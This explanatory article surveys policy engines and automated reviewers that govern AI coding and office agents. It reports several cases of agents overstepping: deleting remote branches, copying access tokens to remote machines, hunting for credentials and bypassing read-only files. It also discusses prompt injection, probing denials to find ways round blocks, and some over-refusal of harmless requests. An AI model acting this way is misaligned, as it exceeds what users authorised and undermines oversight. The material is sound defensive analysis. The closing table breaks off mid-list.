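# Policy engines that AI agents can consult: queries, explained denials, permission requests and appeals

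## What is a policy engine that an agent can talk to?

A policy engine is the part of a computer system that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. Companies have long used them to control which employees may open a file or approve a payment. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating software. It needs similar control because it can delete files, send data and spend money faster than a supervisor can follow. Older engines mostly return only a yes or a no. Some of the engines that now govern agents also let the agent read some of the rules before it acts, learn why a step was refused, ask for a permission it lacks and, in some products, have a refusal reconsidered.

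### Where the check happens

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" while it works on a task. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats the cycle until it finishes or needs a person's input.

The model can only produce text, so another program, the harness, has to act on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request and a list of tools, such as a shell, which runs typed commands. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.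 One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

The policy engine sits between the model's tool call and the harness's execution of it, when the action exists only as text. If the engine refuses the call, the harness has to return something in place of the tool's output, and the model reads it on the next round. This makes a conversation possible, because the refusal reaches the agent through the same channel as a file listing or an error message and can carry whatever text the designers choose.

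A sandbox, by contrast, is a technical boundary around the running program that fixes which folders the agent can write to, whether it can reach the network and which paths stay protected. OpenAI combines a sandbox, which limits what Codex can do, with an approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask, for example before it steps outside the sandbox. A sandbox that allows network access will let the agent delete data on a remote server as easily as download a file, because it checks where a command reaches rather than whether the user wanted it.

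An engine at this checkpoint can offer the agent three services. It can answer queries about what the rules permit before the agent acts, explain a denial by giving the rule or reason behind it, and grant a permission by widening the agent's limits on request, usually for a stated action and a limited time. An appeal, which asks for a second look at a refusal, can also end in a grant. A mistaken grant does damage directly because it changes the agent's limits, while answers and explanations only give the agent information.

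### One clean-up request, five designs

Programmers keep parallel versions of their code as branches, either locally on their own machines or remotely on a server where colleagues may be using them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern matching a group of them and issued a delete command. Anthropic built its reviewer, a second language model that judges proposed actions, to block such a command because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. What the agent does next depends a good deal on the form the block takes.

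The least communicative form is a silent filter, which hides forbidden tools from the agent. According to Google's *Policy engine*, part of the documentation for the Gemini CLI coding agent, a rule that denies a tool outright also keeps it out of the model's context. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* describes the same arrangement for Amazon's cloud platform, where forbidden tools do not appear when an agent requests the list of tools. If branch deletion were a separate, forbidden tool, the agent would not see it, and would probably tidy up what it could or report that it could not do the rest. But coding agents mostly delete branches through the shell, and hiding the shell would prevent nearly everything else they do. Gemini CLI hides a tool only when a rule denies every use of it, so a rule against one kind of shell command leaves the shell visible and blocks the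 command when the agent tries to run it.

That refusal can be a bare denial, from which the agent learns only that the call did not run. A prohibition may then look much the same to the agent as a dead network connection or an expired password. Trying another route is sensible when the connection is dead or the password has expired, but wrong when the action is prohibited. The agent in the branch case might, in good faith, try the same deletion through the server's web interface.

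An explained denial adds the rule or the reason. Google lets administrators attach a message to a rule, such as the documentation's example "Deletion is permanent", and sends it to both the model and the user. In AWS's sample denial, the reason given is that no policy applies to the request, so the engine denies it by default. The agent can then rule out a technical fault, but it gets no hint of what would be acceptable. If the agent with the branches received the full reasoning above, it could delete the local branches and leave the rest, or list the remote ones and ask which to delete. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a blocked agent in most Claude Code sessions receives the name of the matching rule instead of a written explanation. A label for destructive actions would steer the agent away from deleting, but the agent would not learn from it that the vagueness of the request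 was also a reason for the denial.

An agent can also read rules before it acts. Bolin shows that Codex opens each session with a message that describes the sandbox, lists the writable folders and sets out when to ask the user. If such a message had included a line about remote deletions, the agent could have asked before it constructed its pattern. Readable rules still need a separate check, because an agent may break a rule it has read. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued real coding sessions with a task that required the agent to edit a file, and then made the file read-only. All three models they tested sometimes got round the protection. When the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 carried on.

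In the fullest design, the agent can send the policy engine requests and appeals. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex can request approval for a specific action that its sandbox does not allow, and a separate reviewer agent returns a decision with a rationale. In the branch case, the agent might submit a command that names three remote branches, learn that the user never mentioned them, and ask the user to approve the list. If the user approves, the agent can retry that exact command once, but the reviewer can still refuse it.

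A single product can combine several of these. In Gemini CLI, one rule format covers hiding a tool, refusing a call with or without a message, and asking the user to decide.

### Why the job moved from people to software

Until recently, an agent that needed permission nearly always asked a person. Claude Code, for example, asked its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative snapshot of internal use at OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions crossed the sandbox boundary. Under manual approval, each of those 720 would have interrupted somebody. People who face this many prompts stop reading them, which engineers call approval fatigue.

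Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts; an earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself because most of the commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them, which is more telling because it shows that they can object when they look. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, since a person may reject a plan only to pursue another approach they prefer, without having spotted a danger. In a controlled study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through.

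Anthropic has a product to promote here, but independent surveys point the same way. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference well within chance. It was higher among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, than among those who did not (70% against 43%). In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The answers in both surveys are self-reported, so people are probably less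 careful than these figures suggest.

Fatigue is part of the problem, but the prompts are also often hard to judge, even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt for the branch deletion would have had the same weakness, because it would have shown the matching pattern without listing the branches that matched.

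Many users give up on permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues describe people switching Codex to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox blocks nothing, or writing allow rules that are far too broad. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command that begins with the word python. A Python script can do almost anything, so such a rule allows almost everything. In Anthropic's settings data, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, many of them just as broad, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed.

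Both companies responded by replacing the human approver with a model. This solves the problem of attention, but an automatic layer that only refuses gives the agent no correction. A person who refused the branch deletion could have added "only the local ones". With no person there to explain a refusal, the engine has to provide the explanation, because otherwise one wrongly blocked harmless action could end hours of unattended work. Anthropic gives roughly this reason for sending denials back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path.

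### Four sources of dangerous actions

How much an explanation helps depends on why the agent proposed the action. Anthropic distinguishes four causes.

An overeager action is one that the agent takes to help with the task but that goes beyond what the user authorised. Lim and Neo distinguish this from scheming and sabotage, in which the model works towards goals that diverge from the user's. They also cite recent reports by Moonshot, Anthropic and OpenAI of overeager actions by their own models. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, under which the action must fall outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises and must either change something or read from a location marked in advance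 as sensitive. Their leading example resembles the branch case. A user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a system's passwords. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted the password file.

Qu and colleagues also found that the rate of overstepping depends heavily on whether the prompt states the scope of the user's consent. On matched scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs when the prompt included that statement and in 17.1% when the researchers removed it. They treat this as a warning to test designers, because an agent that has the boundary in writing no longer needs to infer it. The result is encouraging for policy engines, because an engine can state the boundary to the agent.

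An agent makes an honest mistake when it misunderstands what its action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or a colleague's branch for its own. Anthropic classifies the branch deletion as overeager, but an agent that believed the remote branches were the user's private copies would have issued the same command by mistake.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, to make it do the attacker's task instead of the user's. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests each model for it.

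Blocking the call stops the damage in all four cases, but the effect of explaining the block depends on the agent. An overeager or mistaken agent is still working for the user, and an explanation can help it correct its behavior. A hijacked or misaligned agent can use the same explanation to look for a way around the block. The engine often cannot distinguish these cases because the command is the same.

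An agent that can argue its case may persuade a reviewer to approve a request that should be refused. Every answer, including a correct refusal, also reveals a little more about where the limits are, which an agent can exploit by making requests and studying the responses.

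## What can an agent find out before it acts?

The rules in Codex's opening message come from the user's settings and don't change with the task, so Codex can't tell from them whether a particular payment or email is part of what the user asked for. Sending money is appropriate if the user asked for a refund, but not if they asked for a summary of their inbox. A fixed rule has to allow the payment in both cases or forbid it in both.

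Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe an experimental engine from Google that writes a new policy for every request. The agent can read that policy before it starts work.

### A policy for a single task

When a request arrives, a language model separate from the agent reads the user's prompt and the available tools' documentation. It drafts a policy with a rationale, checks the draft against a list of possible faults and writes a final version. Sapien then adds the policy, the code behind its conditions and the rationale to the agent's context, the text its model reads on every round.

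The policy defines which sequences of tool calls the agent may make. Its notation comes from regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text. Under the policy `read_inbox . send_email`, for example, the agent can't send an email until it has read the inbox. Other symbols stand for a choice between calls, repetition, and two subtasks whose steps may mix in any order. A policy can also restrict a call's arguments, either to a fixed value or with a predicate, a short function that returns true or false and can use the results of earlier calls.

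A policy for the request "Pay my Acme invoice" has to use the results of earlier tool calls, because the prompt names the vendor but not the amount. The agent learns the amount only when it reads the invoice list, so the policy makes it read the list first, fixes the payee as Acme and checks the proposed amount against the list. These checks block a payment attempted before the list is read, a payment to another vendor and a payment of an invented amount. A list of permitted tools would allow all three, because the task needs both the reading tool and the paying tool.

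Some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, cannot be checked by a short function. A predicate may instead send a yes-or-no question to a language model, which receives only the texts it has to compare. The model can answer wrongly, either by mistake or because of planted text, but the damage is limited because the rest of the policy still fixes the recipient and the number of emails.

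### Following the agent through the policy

Suppose the user wants the agent to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and answer a question from Bob. For each task, the policy allows one inbox search followed by one action, and the agent can interleave the steps of the two tasks. Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton, a diagram of stages in which only certain tool calls lead from one stage to the next.

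The agent first searches for "Bob". The policy doesn't restrict the search terms, so this search could be for either errand, and Sapien keeps track of both possibilities. The agent then searches for "Acme". Sapien allows this too, because one search remains under each possibility. Sapien now has two possible accounts of what happened. Either the "Bob" search was for Bob's question and the "Acme" search was for the invoice, or the reverse.

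Next the agent proposes to forward message 9. The predicate on forwarding is true only if the message is an Acme invoice that the invoice search returned. Only the second account meets this condition, so Sapien permits the call and drops the first account. When the agent proposes to reply to message 7, Sapien checks the message against the results of the "Bob" search and permits the reply.

Sapien refuses a call when none of the accounts it still holds allows that call. It would refuse to forward a message before any search, to forward a newsletter instead of the invoice, or to forward the invoice twice. It would also refuse a third search, even if the first two had failed to find the invoice. An agent that has read the policy can anticipate this search limit and choose its search terms carefully.

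Three functions connect the automaton to the harness. The `init` function creates the policy. The `can_advance` function takes a proposed tool call and returns a verdict, with a reason if the call is denied. The `advance` function records the result once a permitted call has run. Because `can_advance` leaves the record of progress unchanged, an agent that is refused can propose something else from the same point in the policy.

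The harness calls `can_advance` only after the agent has proposed a real tool call. If the verdict is yes, the call runs. The agent cannot ask whether a hypothetical call would be allowed, so all its advance knowledge comes from reading the policy and working out what it implies.

### Asking for the rest of the policy

The agent does start the exchange at one point. Take the request "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob". The generator cannot determine which tools the tasks will need until the page has been read. Permitting everything after the page loads would barely restrict the agent, so the generator permits one call, to fetch that page, and follows it with a deferred hole, a placeholder for rules that do not exist yet.

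Once the page has loaded, the agent has to call a tool named `resolve`. Sapien then combines the page's text with a short instruction, runs the policy generator again and replaces the hole with the new rules. If the list includes forwarding Acme's invoice to accounting and emailing Alice a summary of some notes, the new rules allow one forwarded message and one email, each to a fixed recipient.

The agent decides when to make this request but cannot choose its wording. It names the hole, and Sapien builds the instruction from a function the generator wrote earlier and from the results of calls the agent has already made. The agent cannot add a reason why it should have more access.

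Sapien keeps the agent's words out of policy generation for the same reason that it normally keeps out web pages and emails. Language models cannot reliably resist prompt injection, and an attacker who could influence the policy could make it allow the attack. The first policy therefore depends only on the user's prompt and the tool documentation. Sapien can still use outside data during enforcement, for example to compare a payment with an invoice, but only in checks that already exist. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a similar separation, in which a model compiles the agent's authorisation from the user's request before the agent sees any external content.

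A deferred hole looks like a breach of this principle, since text from a web page does reach the generator. Tiffany and colleagues answer that the user has delegated the task to the page, as if its text had been part of the prompt. This seems right for a to-do list the user wrote, but less convincing for a request such as "follow the instructions in this notice", where a stranger may have written the notice. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge the danger, and in their worst-case security test they assume that a hole filled from text an attacker controls permits every tool.

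### What a wrong policy costs

An agent that reads a mistaken policy will plan its actions to fit that policy, and the engine will enforce it. The simplest way to measure the effect of the mistake is to count the harmless tasks the agent still completes.

Tiffany and colleagues ran four models on AgentDojo, a set of 97 short office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. Each model completed one to five fewer tasks with Sapien than with no policy, and zero to two fewer with a simpler engine that only generates a list of permitted tools for each task. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks across 32 applications, only Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the full set, and its success rate with Sapien was within 4% of its rate without a policy. On a sample of 20 of these tasks, the four models completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. Differences of one or two tasks per model are too small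 to rank the designs, but they make a large drop in task completion unlikely.

Sapien's policies ruled out most of the attacks in the worst-case test, even with a fully hijacked agent. The main drawback is the added time. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 seconds without a policy. On AgentDojo, writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time.

The failures mostly come from information the generator lacks. In one AgentDojo task, the prompt contained "London Luxury Hotel", so the policy required that name, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In another, the user wanted to change a "standing order" for rent. The environment stored it as a one-time payment, and the model that judged the condition interpreted the prompt literally and rejected the update. Other policies left out a reading tool that the agent turned out to need. An agent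 may work out that "London Luxury" is the right hotel, but it cannot pass this on to the generator. Of the 20 AgentDojo runs in which Sapien refused at least one call, 11 failed, usually because Sapien had refused the action the user asked for.

An agent under a stricter engine doesn't always complete fewer tasks, though. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The simpler engine withheld the email tool for the whole task because the prompt did not mention sending anything, so the agent failed when the list required a reply. Sapien left a hole, and the rules that filled it allowed email only to the sender of the list. Sapien can permit limited use of a tool instead of either allowing all uses or withholding it entirely.

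The quality of the policy also depends on how specific the prompt is. If the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob and the user says "reply to Bob", Sapien permits a reply to either. The request to "clean up old branches" is similarly ambiguous, so the generator is likely to write a broad policy that permits the remote deletion. Shell commands are also harder to check, because a predicate can test an amount or a recipient far more easily than what an arbitrary script will do.

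### Three other designs

Sapien gives the agent the rules at the start and leaves it to plan. The system in *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) instead tells the agent what to do next. It works with customer-service agents, whose policies often set out procedures as well as prohibitions. To take payment for an overdue phone bill, for example, the agent has to check that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, tell the customer to look at it, wait for the customer to accept, take the payment and confirm that the bill is marked as paid. An engine that examines only the payment call would detect a missed earlier step late, and would never detect a skipped final confirmation.

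PolicyGuide turns the company's written policy into a graph of such steps. Each time the customer sends a message, the runtime calls a second language model, the verifier, before the agent replies. The verifier goes through the graph from its last recorded position, looks for evidence that the agent has met each requirement, and stops at the first missing step, which the agent receives as guidance. When the prerequisites are complete, the verifier marks the tool that changes the customer's account as available. If the agent calls the tool too early, the runtime removes the call and runs the verifier again. The runtime does this only once per customer message, so an agent that ignores the guidance and repeats the call will get through. Kang and colleagues describe the system as advisory for this reason.

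They tested it on τ²-bench, which simulates customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company, and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the average success rate across the three settings rose from 42% to 62%. In telecom, it rose from 19% to 61%, and about three quarters of that gain came on tasks where the agent had to carry out a permitted change. Telecom also has the most ordered procedures. In the shop, where most rules are simple conditions, the rate went from 60% to 61%, a difference well within chance. The verifier added $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost of each task, and conversations took more than five times as long.

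The guidance can also be wrong. In a separate audit of 18 failures, Kang and colleagues traced 10 to the verifier calling for a transfer to a human too early.

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud memory system of the same name, in which the agent looks up policies itself by calling a tool named `retrieve_policy`. The agent sees a list of headings for actions such as cancelling an insured booking, picks the relevant ones and receives the full entries. Each entry lists when the rule applies, what the agent must verify, who is eligible and what to do. This suits long conversations, in which a customer may begin with a question about baggage and end by cancelling the trip. PolicyBank does only half of a policy engine's job, because it informs the agent but doesn't block any tool calls.

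During testing, a developer points out a wrong outcome, and another model rewrites the policy entry. The main purpose of this is to correct rules whose wording doesn't match what the company meant. For example, one airline policy offers compensation to customers who complain about a delay "and want to change or cancel" their booking. Read literally, it denies compensation to a delayed customer who is happy to keep the booking, although the company meant to pay that customer too.

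Choi and colleagues measured this on tasks built around such gaps. In the airline setting, Gemini 3 Pro solved 1% of the tasks with the original policy in its prompt and 74% with PolicyBank. The first figure is so low because they took the gaps from tasks that four leading models had consistently failed. The improvement comes from better rules, so it is little evidence of the value of being able to look rules up. Retrieval did slightly worse than putting all the entries in the agent's context, but it remains practical when the rulebook is too long to include.

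A rulebook that changes with experience can also get worse. After feedback on one insurance case, PolicyBank broadened the rule so far that, in a second case, the agent approved a cancellation it should have refused. PolicyBank then narrowed the rule after feedback on the second case.

The Open Agent Passport gives the agent the least information before it acts. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes it as a standard for deterministic pre-action authorisation, in which fixed rules decide on every tool call before it runs and the same inputs always produce the same decision. The passport is a signed file that lists an agent's capabilities and limits, such as the largest payment it may make. The agent's software framework starts the check automatically. The engine confirms that the passport is valid and covers this kind of action, then applies the detailed rules.

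The policy engine returns allow, deny or escalate. An agent that tries to charge $500 when the limit is $100 gets a denial with a code for an exceeded limit and a readable explanation. Escalate would pass the decision to a person, but the reference software does not implement it yet. In the process that Uchibeke describes, the engine reads the passport, and the agent learns of a limit only by exceeding it. But the engine's answers are consistent, so an agent that has run into a limit once can rely on it afterwards.

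Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the reference software, reports a median decision time of 53 milliseconds, not counting the network. He also ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy 74.6% of attempts succeeded, and under the strictest policy none of 879 did. But the strictest policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero, so the engine refused everything. This result confirms that persuading the agent does not get round the engine's check, but it does not show how well a policy that permits some payments would separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

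### Does seeing the policy change what agents do?

None of these studies keeps the engine the same and changes only whether the agent can see the policy. That comparison would separate the benefit of knowing the rules from the benefit of having them enforced.

On Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with and without a policy, it needed about 20% fewer rounds with Sapien. Tiffany and colleagues think this is because the staged policy showed the agent the order of the steps. But Sapien also blocked wrong steps and explained each refusal, and either could have reduced the number of rounds. When Tiffany and colleagues tested their simpler engine on AgentDojo, the agents could see the list of permitted tools, and the engine had to block only one call across all four models. On Toolathlon, when the list lacked a tool that the agent believed it needed, the agent kept retrying until it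 hit a limit of 200 attempts.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) tests another guard on AgentDojo. The agent could see the policy in all four conditions, including the one with no guard, so the results cannot show what effect seeing the policy has.

Two experiments come closer by removing the engine. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to lead it into breaking a rule, for example by making a transfer above a limit. The agent broke the rule in 98.5% of these cases without the policy in its prompt and in 14.8% with it. With the policy, it also refused 8.8% of the harmless requests. The comparison exaggerates the policy's effect, because the researchers had built the cases from rule-breaking calls made by an agent that could not see the policy, so the first figure was bound to be close to 100%. The second figure is more informative, and it fits Lim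 and Neo's finding that a written prohibition stops some models but not all.

In the other experiment, a variant of PolicyGuide, Kang and colleagues put the graph of steps in the agent's own prompt and removed the verifier. The agent already had the written policy, so this tested whether a clearer version would help. It helped a little with refusing forbidden changes in the airline and telecom settings. It did not improve results in any setting on tasks where the agent had to carry out a permitted change, and in the shop the success rate on these tasks fell from 56% to 31%. With the verifier restored, the rate was 69%. The samples are small, at 40 tasks each for the shop and telecom settings, but the results suggest that in long procedures, keeping track of which steps are done is harder than knowing the steps.

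*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, is the closest test with an engine in place. The engine labels data as trusted or untrusted. Once the agent has read untrusted text, such as an email from outside, any action with consequences needs a person's approval. Earlier agents of this kind did not know the rule, so they would open an email early on and trigger approvals they could have avoided. The new agent, Prudentia, can see the labels and the rule for each tool, so it can leave the email unopened if the task allows, or ask the user to vouch for it first. If the email contains ten jobs, vouching for it interrupts the user once, rather than ten times for separate approvals.

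Under the same enforcement, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without human help than the best earlier agent, and cut interruptions by a factor of up to 1.9. Kolluri and colleagues introduced the visible rules together with the option of vouching for data and a tool that makes the agent justify opening untrusted text, so the results don't show how much the visible rules contributed. The email example suggests that visible rules are likely to matter most when the agent has another way to do the task and would otherwise discover the limit only after taking a step it cannot undo.

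## How does a coding agent ask for permission, and who answers?

A coding agent can get a decision on an action outside its limits in two ways. It can request permission, but only if it recognises that it needs to. Or it can issue the tool call, and the harness sends the call to a reviewer whether or not the agent recognised that it needed permission. Codex relies mostly on requests and Claude Code on automatic checks, while Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses both. In all three, a model can now make the decision that a person used to make.

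### Codex: a request at the edge of the sandbox

By default, Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit the project folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. If it needs to download a software package, it asks to run the download command outside the sandbox, which OpenAI calls requesting escalation. With Auto-review switched on, the harness sends this request to a second Codex agent instead of the user. The reviewer considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the damage the command could do, then returns a decision with a rationale. The command runs if the reviewer approves it; after a refusal, the first agent has to find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user.

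Some reviews start without a deliberate request. OpenAI also has the reviewer check network connections that the sandbox has blocked, edits to files outside the writable folders and visits to new websites. Switching on Auto-review changes only who answers, so the agent gets no extra network access or writable folders.

Trębacz and colleagues use a separate reviewer to judge the agent's requests instead of letting the agent judge its own. They chose this because developers optimise the agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat the boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to make the decision, and its developers can test and improve it separately from the agent.

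The reviewer never sees an action that stays inside the sandbox. If the sandbox allows the agent to delete files in the project folder, the agent can delete the user's only copy of a file without triggering a review.

### What happened to 10,000 actions

In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After those denials, the agent continued by a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. The user therefore faced 3 interruptions instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction, which is close to the "roughly 200x" that OpenAI reports for Codex sessions in general.

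The snapshot is illustrative, and the proportions depend on the kind of work and how the user has set up the sandbox. It also doesn't show which decisions were right. Some of the 713 approvals may have been for actions a careful user would have refused, and some of the 7 denials may have blocked harmless actions.

The sandbox settled about 93% of the actions before they reached the reviewer, so its settings matter at least as much as the reviewer's judgement. If a user makes another folder writable, some of the 720 actions that went to the reviewer would join the 9,280 that didn't. OpenAI recommends such changes for routine work, as long as they are narrow. For example, a rule that allows one particular test command avoids many routine requests to the reviewer without the dangers of a blanket rule for Python.

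### Claude Code: a check the agent doesn't ask for

Claude Code's auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers. The first contains tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, along with whatever the user's rules allow. The second contains edits to files in the project folder, which run without review because the user can inspect them later through version control. Everything else, including web requests, file operations outside the project and most shell commands, goes to the third tier, where a reviewer that Anthropic calls the classifier examines each call.

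The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model is told to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. This takes little compute but produces false alarms. If the verdict is to allow, as it is for most calls, the call runs. If the verdict is to block, the model gets the same material again and reasons before deciding, which corrects many of the false alarms. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the processing from the first.

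In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking for permission. A policy engine that only reviews requests would have missed this search. Anthropic designed the classifier to block it without waiting for the agent to ask, because the tokens might have been meant for a different task. In Codex, the same search would go unreviewed if the sandbox let the agent read those files. Claude Code has a similar gap, since ordinary file reads skip the classifier.

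The tiers have some exceptions. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the user's broadest allow rules, such as one that permits any Python script, so that the most powerful commands can't bypass the classifier. In an interactive session, Claude Code prompts the user the first time the agent uses a file tool to read outside its working folders. When a command could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code first checks whether any exist and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic has changed the default classifier model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 since auto mode launched in March 2026.

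The user can set limits in ordinary conversation too. According to Anthropic's current documentation, if the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks a deployment that its standard rules would allow. The limit holds until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent concludes that the review has taken place. But the limit exists only in the transcript, so it is lost if Claude Code drops the message when condensing a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must hold.

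An agent can delegate part of a job to a subagent, which receives the agent's instruction as if it came from the user. A task that the user never requested would then look fully authorised. The classifier can recognise the task as the first agent's choice only before the subagent starts, so it reviews the instruction then.

### Cursor: a reviewer that can open the files

Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a sequence of checks that combines features of Codex and Claude Code. Calls on the user's list of permitted actions run immediately. Other shell commands run in a sandbox if they can work within its limits. Everything else goes to a classifier, including web requests, calls to outside tools and commands that need more access than the sandbox gives. If a sandbox restriction makes a command fail, the agent can rerun it outside the sandbox, subject to the classifier's review. This resembles an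 escalation request in Codex, because the agent chooses to seek an exception after reaching a limit. Web requests go to review automatically, as in Claude Code.

A reviewer can't always judge a command from its text. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the example of `python script.py`, whose safety depends on what the script contains. Cursor's classifier can therefore open the script, search the project and list its folders before it decides, but it can't change anything. Codex's reviewer can also make read-only checks but rarely does, according to OpenAI.

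Each review delays the action, so Cursor uses small models as reviewers, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with a Claude Haiku model as the fallback. Gomes and McPeak found that less reasoning did not always make the reviewer faster, because a model that had trouble interpreting the policy could take longer and reach a worse answer.

After a block, the agent receives an explanation and can try another approach. If it still thinks the action makes sense, Cursor shows the user an approval prompt. The user makes the final decision, but the agent determines whether the user is asked. Cursor reports that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Comparing the 4% with the 1% in OpenAI's snapshot doesn't show which product is stricter, because the two products send different actions to review.

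### Asking for wider limits

An escalation request covers a single command, but Codex can also use the `request_permissions` tool to ask for network or file access that later commands will need. *Improve granular approval policy prompt*, a change to Codex's source code, contains the agent's instruction to request only the specific permissions the task requires. *Codex CLI Approval Framework* (2026), a developer's guide, gives the example of write access to one folder outside the project. A grant like this saves repeated requests, but a mistaken one can do more harm than a mistaken approval of one command, because it also covers commands the agent hasn't written yet.

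Users can decide in advance which kinds of request they receive. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists separate switches for several categories, and Codex automatically rejects requests in any category that is switched off. The example policy in OpenAI's *config sample* lets the agent ask for an exception to run a command outside the sandbox, but rejects requests for new limits made through `request_permissions`.

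Claude Code has a narrower version for network access. Sandboxed commands have no network access by default, so the agent lists the hosts a command needs when it submits the command. A classifier evaluates the command and the list together. If it approves, the command can reach those hosts, and the approval covers only that command.

Developers who build agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a programming kit based on Claude Code, can write a function, `canUseTool`, to answer permission requests. The harness calls it when no earlier check has decided whether a tool call may run. Those checks are, in order, the developer's hooks (small programs that run before a tool does), the deny rules, the ask rules, the permission mode and the allow rules. The function might show a prompt to a person or apply the company's own test. In the default mode, a call that needs approval fails if the developer has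 provided no way to approve it.

In this arrangement, the agent makes an ordinary tool call, and the developer's function treats it as a permission request, without the agent writing a separate one. To ask a question in words, the agent uses another tool, `AskUserQuestion`, whose calls also go to the developer's function. The `dontAsk` mode refuses both these questions and any tool call that would have needed a prompt.

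If a developer writes a safety check into `canUseTool` but also puts the tool on the allow list, the allow list approves most of the tool's calls before they reach the check. Anthropic recommends putting such checks in a hook, which runs first.

### What to do about a missing permission

Most of these products tell the agent that it lacks permission without working out which permission would be enough. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a research framework from the University of Washington that calculates the answer. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for January 2026. When the agent makes a call, code supplied by the application determines what the call needs, and AC4A subtracts what the user has already granted:

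resource_difference(Need, Have) → Remaining

Suppose the agent wants to read events from 1 January to 15 February, and the calendar grants access by the month. The call needs read access to January and February. If the user has granted only January, February remains, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user what is missing. If the user then grants February, or the whole year, nothing remains and a retry succeeds. AC4A repeats the subtraction for each kind of action, so permission to read doesn't include permission to write. The result depends on the application's code. If that code overstates what is missing, AC4A refuses a call it should allow, and if it understates what is missing, the agent gets access that nobody granted.

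The framework has four modes for what happens next.

| Mode | Response to a refusal | Who can add the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the permission and, if it can, names the access that failed | The user |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way to avoid the resource, or asks how to proceed | The user |
| Infer | A language model drafts the missing permission and the agent presents the draft | The user, by approving the draft |
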